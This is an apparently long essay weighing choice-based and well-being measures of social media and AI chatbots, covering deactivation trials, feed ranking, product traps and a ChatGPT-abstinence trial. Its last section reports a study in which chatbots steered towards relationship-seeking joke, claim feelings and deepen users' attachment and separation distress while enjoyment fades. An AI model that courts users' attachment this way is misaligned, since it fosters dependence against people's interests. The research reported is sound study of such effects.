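To compare the two verdicts, we need them in the same unit. In the researchers' survey, an extra $10,000 of annual income went with 0.027 SD more subjective well-being, after adjusting for education, age, sex, race and political party. Using the method from the previous section,

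0.09 ÷ 0.027 × $10,000 ≈ $33,300 a year

$33,300 × 4/52 ≈ $2,600 for four weeks

Allcott and colleagues round the yearly figure to about $30,000. By this reckoning, four weeks without Facebook did a typical leaver as much good as $2,600. The payment she asked for implies that leaving was instead a loss of up to about $100, since everyone in this comparison asked for less than $102. For the full sample, including people who wanted more, the implied loss was $100 at the median and $180 on the weighted average.

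The $2,600 figure is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Like most figures of this kind, it relies on a correlation between income and well-being, and it treats one month's gain as one month's share of a permanently higher income. But money would have to be about 26 times as effective at raising well-being as the correlation implies to bring the figure down to $100. A different exchange rate between money and well-being would change the size of the gain but never turn it into a loss, so the disagreement over whether leaving was good for people doesn't depend on that rate.

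The same slope also helps test whether the leavers were happier because they had been paid. A payment of $102 for four weeks is equivalent to about $1,300 a year, which would correspond to an increase of less than 0.004 SD. An unexpected windfall might please people more than ordinary income does, but its effect would have to be more than 20 times as large to account for 0.09 SD.

### The 2020 election experiments

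A much larger team, including researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran two similar experiments before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report results for 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The academics on the team had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

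Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds, and the researchers enrolled people who were willing to leave for $25 a week. Fewer than 1 percent of those invited completed the study. The researchers assigned 27 percent of participants to leave for six weeks for $150, and the rest to leave for only the first week for $25. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media, and both had left it. The study measured the effect of staying away for five more weeks, compared with going back after one.

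At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks. People who left Facebook for the full period scored 0.060 SD better on an index of the three answers, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 SD better. These effects are small. The researchers calculate that the average effect on a single question is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". They also cite a review in which psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by 0.27 SD on average. The effect of leaving Facebook was about 22 percent as large, and the effect of leaving Instagram about 15 percent.

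| Improvement among people who left, in SDs | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Happiness | 0.08 | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Depression | 0.09 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Anxiety | 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.12 | not reported | not reported |

The Instagram result is statistically significant on its own, with a p-value of 0.016, but not after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three would pass at the 5 percent level by chance even if leaving had no effect on anything. After the correction they had planned in advance, the figure was 0.14 for Instagram, well above their threshold of 0.05, and 0.002 for Facebook. The correction affects how much confidence the Instagram estimate deserves, but not the estimate itself, which is 0.041. Readers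 who care only about mood may think the political outcomes should not count against the result, and the researchers report the uncorrected figure for them.

Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger people. Among people who left Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained the most, at 0.111 SD. The estimates for the other groups were less than half as large and were not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits a widespread worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the differences among the four Instagram groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Heavy users did not gain detectably more than light users. People who had felt worse at the start did not gain detectably more than others either, although they had in 2018.

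The effects may have been smaller in 2020 than in 2018 simply by chance. The margin of error around the 2020 Facebook estimate is about 0.03 SD either way, so its upper end reaches the 2018 estimate, which was itself less precise. Any lasting benefit from the stayers' own week away would also have narrowed the gap between the groups, but this explanation seems unlikely. They had been back for five weeks by the final survey, which asked only about the last four, and about 90 percent of them were using the platform on any given day. The lack of a life-satisfaction question does not explain the smaller effects, because happiness, depression and anxiety all changed less than in 2018.

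The study may be most informative about what people did with the time they saved. Over a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on its app but only 9 minutes a day less on all apps combined, because they spent a few minutes more on each of several others, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it but did not detectably reduce their total app use. In 2018, when the researchers had to rely on people's own reports of their time, leaving Facebook had seemed to reduce other online activity as well.

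The 2020 experiments mostly compared one attention-holding app with a mixture of others. If every such app lowered its users' mood by about the same amount per minute, a person who swapped Instagram for TikTok would feel no different. A trial would then find no effect, even though she might feel much better without any of them. A small effect from leaving one app is therefore weak evidence that engagement-driven influence as a whole does little harm.

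Prices and reports still conflict at these smaller effect sizes. The participants had agreed to leave for $25 a week, so by their prices, five more weeks away would be a loss of at most $125. At the 2018 exchange rate, a gain of 0.060 SD for five weeks is worth about $2,100, though this is a rough guide because the two indexes differ.

### What the smaller trials add

Researchers have run dozens of other trials, mostly with students and mostly lasting one to three weeks. Reviewers who pool them usually report Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, combined 32 articles covering 5,544 people and found an improvement in subjective well-being of 0.17, which they regard as only weak support for restricting social media. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental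 Health*, a 2026 preprint covering 35 studies and 7,160 people, reports improvements of 0.22 for depressive symptoms, 0.19 for anxiety and 0.36 for well-being. The well-being figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.63.

These figures are several times larger than those from the two 2020 experiments, which together had more than four times as many participants as all 35 studies in the preprint. One possible reason is that many of the smaller trials restricted social media in general, so participants could not switch to another platform. Another is that small trials produce results that vary more by chance, and striking results are easier to publish. In the seven earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues compared with their own, effects ranged from 0.02 SD, in a trial with 151 people, to 0.47 SD, in a trial with 140. The average, weighted toward the more precise trials, was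 0.11 SD.

May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, tried to correct for unpublished results, and their estimate for depression fell only from 0.28 to 0.25. But they had just ten trials, which makes missing studies hard to detect. Limiting use had about twice the effect on depression that banning it did, and only the trials that limited use showed a significant benefit when analysed separately. The difference could still be chance. If it is real, it would suggest that people benefit from the first half hour on social media and lose that benefit by quitting, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' model would predict.

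Many trials of quitting or limiting social media have found no effect, and *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* lists several of them. In one, people gave up social media for between one and four weeks, and their daily reports of well-being and loneliness did not change. In another, students limited their use to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks and ended up no happier and no more successful in their studies. In a third, people who gave up Instagram for a week had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression than before, but so did the people who kept using it, so the improvement could not be credited to the break.

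Haidt and Rausch (2026), who argue that social media harms young people, contend that some trials with null results do show a benefit for depression when it is separated from other outcomes. That is possible, and the pooled estimates for depression are fairly consistent. But people who search null results for an outcome that changed will sometimes find one by chance. New trials that named depression as their main outcome beforehand would be more convincing.

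The preprint also estimates that a short-term worldwide cut in social media use could relieve 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. This estimate extrapolates from a few weeks of data on college-aged volunteers to billions of people of all ages. It also assumes that the effect would be the same if everybody cut down at once.

A 2025 trial by Castelo and colleagues dealt with substitution more thoroughly. It used an app to block all mobile internet on participants' smartphones for two weeks, leaving them with calls, text messages and the internet on their computers. Subjective well-being, mental health and the ability to sustain attention all improved on average. With every feed on the phone gone, people spent more time socializing in person, exercising and being outdoors, which may explain part of the benefit. The trial also found that 91 percent of participants improved on at least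 one of the three outcomes. But about 88 percent would have done so by chance if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The averages are better evidence, though they don't show which part of the mobile internet was responsible, since the block removed maps and work email along with TikTok.

### Changing the feed and leaving the app alone

All of these trials removed people's access to something, whether one app or the whole mobile internet. Other researchers have left the app in place and changed how it ranks content.

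The project that produced the 2020 deactivation experiments also tested a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to this feed for three months around the election, and those users spent substantially less time on the platforms. An operator who judged by use would conclude that the engagement-based feed served people better. However, Guess and colleagues mainly measured political outcomes, and they found no significant change in polarization or knowledge. The trial therefore shows that ranking affects how much people use a platform, but not whether using it more made them better off.

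Milli and colleagues addressed that question more directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in 2025. They gathered the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had selected for each participant and those the participant would have seen in a chronological feed, then asked for reactions to both. The ranking favoured emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking had picked for them.

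The researchers then worked out that a feed ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see would contain less anger and partisan hostility, but possibly more posts that users already agreed with. So a feed built on stated preferences would have its own faults, some of which users might never complain about.

The audit is direct evidence that a ranking trained on engagement can differ from what users say they want. It is much weaker evidence about their well-being, because participants were reacting to single posts. Someone may be glad she read a post that briefly made her angry, or she may enjoy each of a hundred posts and still regret staying up to read them.

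## Why do people demand money to give up what makes them feel worse?

The feed user felt better in her months without the feed, yet she wants $100 to go without it again. Similarly, the people who left Facebook for a month in 2018 reported better well-being, on average, than the people who stayed. Yet their month away lowered the payment they wanted for another month off by only about 14 percent.

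Someone who demands $100 to give up a feed that makes her feel worse may wrongly expect it to cheer her up. She may get something from it that well-being surveys miss. She may dislike the feed but dislike being the only one without it even more. Or the $100 may depend more on how someone asked her than on the feed. If she is mistaken, her reports of how she feels are a better guide than her price, but if the surveys leave out something she cares about, the price may be the better guide.

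### Misjudging how the feed will feel

If people overestimate how good an app will make them feel, they should predict better moods than they end up having, and they should demand less money to give it up once they learn from experience.

People do seem to overestimate how good Facebook will make them feel. In a 2014 study by the psychologists Sagioglou and Greitemeyer, which Allcott and colleagues cite as suggestive evidence, participants predicted that 20 minutes on Facebook would make them feel better, but it made them feel worse. Facebook users also ended up in a worse mood than people who spent the time browsing the internet, so screen time alone doesn't explain the effect. Someone who keeps making this mistake will keep going back to Facebook because they expect it to improve their mood, even though it doesn't.

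Baum and Baumann (2021), in *Affective Forecasting Errors in the Context of Social Networking Site Use*, found a similar error among Instagram users, who expected both more good feeling and more bad feeling than they got. Those who expected the most good feeling spent the most time on the app, but how much bad feeling people expected had no connection with how long they spent there.

Some people may use social media because it dulls their emotions. In an experiment described by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, 703 students wrote about a very happy or very sad memory and then used their own social media for three minutes. Happy students became less happy and sad students less sad, which the researchers call emotion dampening. All the students used social media, so we can't tell how much their feelings would have faded without it. But a user who opens the feed to feel less bad after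 a bad day may be predicting its effect quite accurately.

Wrong forecasts don't easily explain why people who had left Facebook for four weeks still wanted most of the original amount to stay off it. Sunstein suggests that they may not have learned much, because the improvement was small and they may not have connected it with leaving. But most of them had apparently noticed the benefit, since about 80 percent said that leaving had been good for them.

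### Knowing better and scrolling anyway

A user can also open an app knowing that she will regret spending the evening on it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much social media use is of this kind. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and used an app to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

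For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Those participants cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. This persistence is a sign of habit, meaning that using an app less today makes it easier to use it less tomorrow.

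The researchers also let some randomly chosen participants set daily time limits that they mostly could not override immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits strict enough to stop them at times and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

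From these results, the researchers estimated that people would use the apps 48 fewer minutes a day, or 31 percent less, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes a day by which the limits reduced use, because lighter use also weakens the habit in the long run. The estimate depends on a model with several simplifying assumptions, most of them deliberately cautious. People also differed widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 for 13 percent.

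Even if nearly a third of use is a mistake, the loss to users may be small. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song on the same experiment, puts it at about $4.62 per person over three weeks. Overuse of 48 minutes a day comes to about 17 hours over that period, so each hour costs the user less than 30 cents. The figure is low because the model compares each extra minute with what the user would otherwise have done. The first minutes past her ideal are almost as good as the alternative, and only the later ones are clearly worse. Across 254 million American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year, whereas estimates of the consumer surplus from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. The researchers conclude that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot out of it.

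Well-being reports from the same experiment imply a much larger value. Participants who were paid to cut back scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of subjective well-being, and they reduced their use by about as much as the model predicts they would with perfect self-control. At the exchange rate from the 2018 Facebook study, that gain over three weeks would be worth about $1,900. This figure is not strictly comparable to the $4.62 that economists get by keeping the choice-based standard and removing the error. The improvement came mostly from better concentration and less distraction, while happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not detectably change. But even if the true value were a hundredth of $1,900, it would be about four times the economists' figure.

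Weak self-control also doesn't explain well why people demand money to give up a future month. Temptation is strongest when the phone is in the user's hand. If she is deciding about a month that starts in four weeks, she should welcome the enforced break as help with her resolutions and ask for less. Yet in 2018, people about to leave Facebook wanted an average of $103 to stay off it for a second month, which would start four weeks later.

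Projection bias could fill the gap. The researchers told participants about the $2.50 bonus three weeks before it began. People who took their habits into account would have started cutting back at once, to make the later reductions easier. The participants cut back by only 12 percent as much as the model predicts for such people, even though they correctly forecast that the bonus would reduce their use after it ended. They seem to have understood habits in the abstract but ignored them when deciding what to do. In the same way, the feed user may know that her craving would fade within a week or two but set her price for the month as if it wouldn't. However, the Facebook leavers had already been away for four weeks when they named their last price, so any remaining craving should have been much weaker. Projection bias probably explains part of the price, but is unlikely to explain most of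 it.

To the extent that the price people demand is a mistake, well-being is a better guide than their uncorrected choices. Its advantage over choices corrected for such mistakes is less clear. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found the overuse without abandoning the choice-based standard, by looking at people's willingness to set limits on themselves.

### What the survey questions leave out

Perhaps the user knows exactly how the feed makes her feel and wants $100 to give it up because she uses it for something other than improving her mood. If so, her price should stay about the same after a month away from the feed, as the leavers' prices mostly did. It should also be higher for people who would lose more, apart from any effect on their mood, by leaving.

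News probably doesn't explain why people demand money to give up Facebook, because those who left did not replace the news they lost. If staying informed had been worth anything like $100 a month to them, they would presumably have found a cheaper way to do it.

Other people are harder to replace. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms and found that the average value of a month's access ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook. They also asked more than 10,000 of these users to list eight connections, including their four closest, and rank them by value. Users valued connections to family and people they lived with most, and those to people they never met in person much less.

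The researchers estimate that a user's own connections account for 23.7 percent of Facebook's value and 8.1 percent of X's, or roughly $24 and $6 a month. They call this a local network effect because it depends on which people a user is connected to, not just on how many people use the platform. The benefit is real, but a question about mood could easily miss it. People who were looking for work valued LinkedIn more than other people did. An unemployed user may find LinkedIn dispiriting and still be right to want money to leave it, because it may help her get a job later even if it doesn't improve her mood now.

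Still, if personal connections are worth $24 a month on Facebook, more than three-quarters of its value comes from something else. The people who left Facebook in 2018 kept Messenger, so they could still talk to anyone they wanted. They lost the chance to see what everyone else was seeing, and to be part of groups and events without someone having to remember to tell them. This kind of belonging may well matter more to people than a few points on a happiness scale.

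This explanation favours the choice-based standard, because a price can reflect anything the user cares about. But it is almost too easy to apply, since someone can say that the surveys missed something whenever prices and reports disagree. To test it properly, researchers would ask people before they leave what they expect to lose, measure whether they lose it, and check whether those who lose the most also ask for the most money. If they do, surveys could be improved to include the missing item, which would bring the two standards closer together.

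### Using an app because everyone else does

A user might also want $100 to quit because she would be left out while her friends kept using the feed. She could wish the feed had never existed and still refuse to quit. Economists call this a product trap, where people use a product because others do but would prefer that nobody had it.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, define the trap by comparing two quantities:

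value of using the app = (using it while others do) − (going without it while others use it)

value of its existence = (using it while others do) − (nobody using it)

For most products, the two quantities are the same. A person who doesn't own a toaster is no worse off when her neighbours have one. But if going without an app is worse when others have it, the first quantity can be positive while the second is negative. The user is then in a trap, even if she isn't irrational, misinformed or weak-willed.

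To measure both quantities, the researchers ran an online experiment in the summer of 2023 with American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. After a practice question about a ride-sharing app, the survey asked users whether they would leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in return for a random amount of money, while other students kept using it. The offer fell each time a student accepted and rose each time she refused, until the survey had narrowed her price to a $20 range. As in the 2018 Facebook study, the payment would depend on a separate offer from a computer, so she could not gain by exaggerating.

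Next, the researchers asked users what price they would accept if all participating students at their university had also received offers to leave. Finally, they asked each student to choose for everybody. One randomly selected student would decide whether all participants at the university, herself included, kept their accounts or deactivated them for four weeks. The researchers promised to pay the other students just enough to make up for their loss. A student who chose deactivation then had to say whether she would still choose it if she could earn $20, $100 or some other amount by leaving everyone's accounts alone. The amount she would turn down was her willingness to pay to get everybody off the app.

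On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to quit on their own, and Instagram users wanted $47. If other students had also received offers to quit, they wanted $39 and $37. But the average TikTok user would pay $24 to have everyone quit, including themselves, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. Sunstein quotes different figures from a 2023 draft, in which TikTok users wanted $59 to quit on their own and would pay $28 to have everyone quit.

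These answers also imply how bad the students thought it would be to leave by themselves. The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it, and leaving by herself would make her another $55 worse off, so being the only one without TikTok is $79 worse than if nobody had it. The table also includes this calculation for Instagram, and its figures are based on the assumption that the other students would accept their offers to leave.

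| Average user's position, compared with nobody on campus using the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it and the others have left | $39 | $37 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it | −$24 | −$6 |
| She has left and the others use it | −$79 | −$53 |

A student is better off using the app whatever the others do, but if everyone uses it, they all end up worse off than if nobody had it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it suggests that a campus pledge to quit TikTok would be fragile, because each student would do best by breaking it. Responses from students who were already off the apps confirm that being off them while others use them makes people worse off. On average, these students would pay $65 to get others off TikTok and $39 to get others off Instagram, though only 25 students in the sample did not use Instagram.

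Averages hide a good deal of disagreement. Without being paid, 60 percent of TikTok users would vote for a joint exit, but only 46 percent of Instagram users would. The vote to leave Instagram would therefore fail, even though the students who wanted to be rid of it felt strongly enough to make its average value negative.

When the researchers asked whether students would rather live in a world without each platform, the ranking reversed. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said yes, compared with 57 percent of Instagram users. Perhaps many TikTok users would enjoy a month off together but not a permanent ban, while Instagram users expected that if only their campus left, too many of their other friends would still be on the app. The share of users counted as trapped depends heavily on how many people leave in the question's scenario and for how long.

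The researchers checked whether students would pay to get rid of any technology that other people use by asking users of navigation apps the same questions. These users placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5 percent preferred a world without them. But they valued the apps' existence less than their own access to them. Since people without a navigation app aren't left out of much, part of the gap between these two values for TikTok and Instagram may reflect a dislike of big technology companies or of other people staring at their phones.

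There are stronger reasons for caution. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among the Instagram users, 39 percent of those who declined wanted a world without the app, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The joint exit also never happened, so the students were making predictions about a world that none of them had tried. It required two-thirds of a university's students to sign up, and the recruiting company's panel covered about 7 percent of undergraduates at the colleges in the study. Participants still put the chance of success for Instagram at about 45 percent, and the researchers concede that their wording came close to deception. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues also disclose in *Product market traps in social media* (2026) that some of them have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded a company that helps groups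 take breaks from social media together.

### What the trap explains, and what it doesn't

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that product traps could help explain why people demand large sums to leave social media despite evidence that it harms their well-being. This explanation is incomplete. In a trap, people are worst off when they alone have left, which is roughly the position of the people whom researchers paid to leave Facebook in 2018. If being left out were as bad as the TikTok students' prices imply, those people should have felt worse, but they reported feeling better.

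The trap explanation could still hold if the fear of missing out is exaggerated, so that people demand money to accept a loss that turns out to be small. It could also hold if the loss is real but questions about happiness and anxiety don't measure it. Either way, it depends on one of the earlier explanations. The students' comments are consistent with both possibilities. Among Instagram users who preferred a world without it, 76 percent said they stayed for fear of missing out. But when the researchers asked this group how they would feel if they alone left, 38 percent mentioned missing out, 35 percent said they wouldn't much care and 18 percent expected to benefit.

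The experiment shows that people's choices, which are usually taken to favour social media, can also be evidence against a platform when the choice is about everybody's access. Bursztyn and colleagues asked students to make such a choice with money at stake, and the average user chose against TikTok. Someone who distrusts happiness surveys can therefore still accept that TikTok may make students worse off, and a company cannot rebut that just by showing that each user would demand money to leave. Aral and colleagues estimate that each platform they studied generates between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States, but they based this on the amounts people would demand to leave alone, so it does not show what the platforms' existence is worth.

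The trap also limits what researchers can learn from deactivation trials. When a trial pays scattered users to leave, researchers never observe a community without the app. Allcott and colleagues made the same point about their Facebook experiment and considered its results most relevant to individuals deciding about their own use.

The effect of removing everyone could be larger or smaller. If everyone in a group of friends left, nobody would miss out on anything, and they might see more of each other. But they would lose a convenient way to organize, and someone who now hears the news from friends on Facebook might find that her friends no longer know it either. A trial also cannot detect harm that falls equally on users and leavers. If phones at the table spoil dinner for everyone, including someone who has quit, comparing her with her friends will show no difference. To measure such effects,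 researchers would have to assign whole schools or towns to leave together and compare them with others that stayed.

### Prices that depend on the question

All of this assumes that the prices are not mostly an artefact of the survey. If they are, changing irrelevant details should easily shift them, and they should be only weakly related to how people use the apps.

The prices people name vary with the question, as the gap between WTP and WTA shows. The $102 offer in the 2018 study may also have pulled later prices towards it. Sunstein thinks some low WTP answers are protests against charging for something that has always been free, and that people who name a high WTA may not be thinking about what else the money could buy.

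But the prices people name are not arbitrary. In the student experiment, the random opening offer explained at most 0.3 percent of the variation in what users wanted for leaving alone. It mattered more when other students had also received offers, in which case a higher opening offer raised TikTok users' prices by about $9. Students who used TikTok every day wanted $23 more to leave than those who used it less often, and Aral and colleagues likewise found that people who spent more time on a platform valued it more. Prices therefore rise with use, but they would also do so if habit inflated them.

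More troubling, the students gave conflicting answers. The researchers asked them to rank three situations, in which they alone left the app, everyone at their university left, or nobody did. About half ranked "nobody leaves" last, so they would rather leave alone than carry on as they were. Yet roughly 90 percent of users had demanded money to leave alone. The ranking was hypothetical and set no time limit, so the answers may not strictly contradict each other. But some students may have asked for payment only because it was offered, and others may have ranked the situations by how they would like to live rather than by what they would choose.

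Flaws in how a study measures prices can more easily change the size of a price than reverse its sign. For example, participants had to share their account names and upload screenshots of their app use, and their prices would have included compensation for that nuisance. But the nuisance was the same whether they left alone or together, so it can't explain why they wanted money to leave alone but would pay to leave together. The 60 percent of TikTok users who chose a joint exit did so in a yes-or-no question, and those answers are harder to distort than dollar amounts. It would be reasonable to trust the direction of these answers more than the $24 figure.

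If the prices people demand are unreliable, the choice-based standard and its case against TikTok both become much less precise. That alone doesn't make the well-being standard better, because survey answers about happiness can also depend on how researchers ask.

The four explanations can all be true of one person. Mistakes probably explain some of the feed user's $100, but the Facebook leavers' prices fell too little for mistakes about mood to explain most of it. A larger part may come from her wish not to be left out. The main open question for researchers is whether she is right about how bad being left out would be for her. The answer determines whether her price or her reports deserve more weight.

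| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence | Implication for the two standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make mistakes | Forecasts are too rosy, people want limits on their own use, and prices fall with experience | Users overestimated the good feeling they would get from Facebook and Instagram, and self-control problems caused about 31 percent of use, but a month away cut prices by only 14 percent | Favours well-being reports over uncorrected choices |
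| Surveys miss what people value | Prices survive experience and are higher for people with more to lose | Most of the price survived, and personal connections account for 8 to 24 percent of platforms' value, but leavers did not replace the news they lost | Favours choices, or surveys that ask about more than mood and satisfaction |
| People are in a product trap | Users want money to leave alone but would pay for everyone to leave | Students wanted $55 to leave TikTok alone and would pay $24 for a joint exit, but people who left Facebook alone felt better, not worse | Choices can condemn a platform when they concern everybody's access, and trials on individuals cannot settle the matter |
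| Prices are artefacts | Irrelevant details move prices, and prices have little to do with use | Some anchoring and conflicting answers, but prices rise with use and opening offers mostly had little effect | Weakens exact dollar figures on both sides without showing that well-being reports are right |

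## What do well-being measures show about AI chatbots?

Someone who quits TikTok is left out while her friends keep using it. This is less of a problem with AI chatbots, since few people use ChatGPT to keep up with friends, although a worker whose colleagues all rely on it may worry about falling behind. So if users demand money to give up a chatbot that makes them no happier, the fear of being left out is probably not much of the reason. Chatbots are also easier to experiment on than feeds. A researcher usually needs Meta's help to change how Facebook ranks posts, but she can give two groups the same chatbot with different personalities and compare their well-being.

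### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. It could not detect use of other AI assistants on phones, so the researchers relied on participants to report it.

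Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 percent of these participants, and only about 3 percent of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also felt 0.10 SD better supported and saw people in person 0.18 SD more often. But neither their emotional state nor a broader measure of psychological well-being detectably improved.

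Only about 8 percent of the written answers mentioned turning to other people instead of AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. About 42 percent described a better social life, and about as many reported little or no change. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used it for more of the day did not benefit more.

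The loneliness result is statistically fragile. Its p-value was 0.028, but loneliness was one of two outcomes that the researchers had chosen in advance to test separately, without correcting for multiple tests. Even a simple correction for those two outcomes would raise the p-value to about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Among people who finished the study, 81 percent of the two-week group stayed off AI for the whole period, compared with 92 percent of the one-day group. These lapses probably made the measured effect smaller, because some people who were supposed to avoid AI still used it.

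A larger share of the one-day group also dropped out. Only 74 percent completed the final survey, compared with 86 percent of the two-week group. One likely reason is that the one-day group stood to earn a bonus of only $5.71, while the two-week group could earn $80. If loneliness fell more among the 82 people who dropped out of the one-day group than among those who stayed, the trial would exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. But dropout would explain the entire effect only if those 82 people improved by roughly 0.4 SD more than the people who stayed, which seems unlikely. The researchers also reweighted their results to allow for the dropouts and got similar estimates.

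Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, 442 participants answered another survey. The two-week group was now 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. The increase from 0.10 could easily be chance, but the benefit had apparently lasted. The two-week group said they were using AI less than the others, but the researchers could not detect a difference in use among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. Perhaps some people kept calling friends after they went back to ChatGPT.

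People could join the trial only if they were willing to stay off AI for $40 a week, so they valued two weeks of AI use at no more than $80. But Zhao and colleagues do not report each person's valuation. We cannot tell whether the people who became less lonely had asked for more or less money than the others, or whether the break reduced the amount they would ask for, as a month off Facebook did in 2018.

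The trial also doesn't show that anything OpenAI did to hold users' attention made them lonelier. Even an assistant that wasn't designed for engagement would answer questions that someone might otherwise have asked her brother, and it would replace more of those conversations as its answers improved.

### Wanting and liking

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave every participant a chatbot and varied how strongly it tried to befriend them.

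An AI model converts text into long lists of numbers as it works out what to write next. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model towards relationship-seeking behaviour, and added a multiple of it to the model's internal state:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the internal state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual at a dose of 0. At +1, it jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and expresses a personal interest in the user. At −1, it is cold and formal.

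The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses between −1 and +1. Participants talked to their model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about British politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and took a final survey a month later.

This design isolates the influence much better than taking ChatGPT away, which also removes recipes, translations and help at work. Everyone in the four-week trial had a chatbot on the same schedule, so any difference between doses comes from how the model behaved. But the fixed schedule means the trial would miss any harm a warm chatbot does by drawing people into longer or later conversations. The researchers also set the warmth themselves, whereas a company might arrive at it by training a model to increase use, but their results show how relationship-seeking affects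 people whatever a company's reason for building it in.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish wanting, the drive to seek something, from liking, the pleasure it gives. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to play more and more while enjoying it less and less. This matters for judging influence because the price someone demands for giving a thing up depends on how much she wants it, while her moment-by-moment ratings show how much she likes it. If she keeps wanting it after her enjoyment has faded, her price will stay high even though her ratings have fallen.

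Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate how engaging a model was, from 0 to 100, after each conversation. In the first session, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points higher than reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models had fallen slightly and ratings of the reserved ones had risen slightly. A developer who compared only first conversations would have overestimated the lasting advantage of relationship-seeking models almost threefold. Participants did not find these models any more helpful than the reserved ones.

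Meanwhile, participants became more attached. Each week, they reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended, a measure called separation distress. Separation distress was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking models. It rose over the month in every group, but faster at higher doses. People who had talked to relationship-seeking models also ended the month about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.

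Using a relationship-seeking model instead of a reserved one for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05). It also had no detectable effect on social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. People's mood immediately after a conversation was 2.5 points better with relationship-seeking models, but that benefit shrank over the weeks.

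Discussing their personal lives for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than discussing politics did.

The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their model, so it may reflect the study ending more than a gradual build-up of dependence. Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model, and 44 percent did, but on average people with relationship-seeking models were no more likely to do so than people with reserved ones.

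The researchers also found that 23 percent of participants had come to want the model more while liking it less. About 25 percent would have done so if wanting and liking had each been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other, so the comparison between models is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a reserved one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal instead of political.

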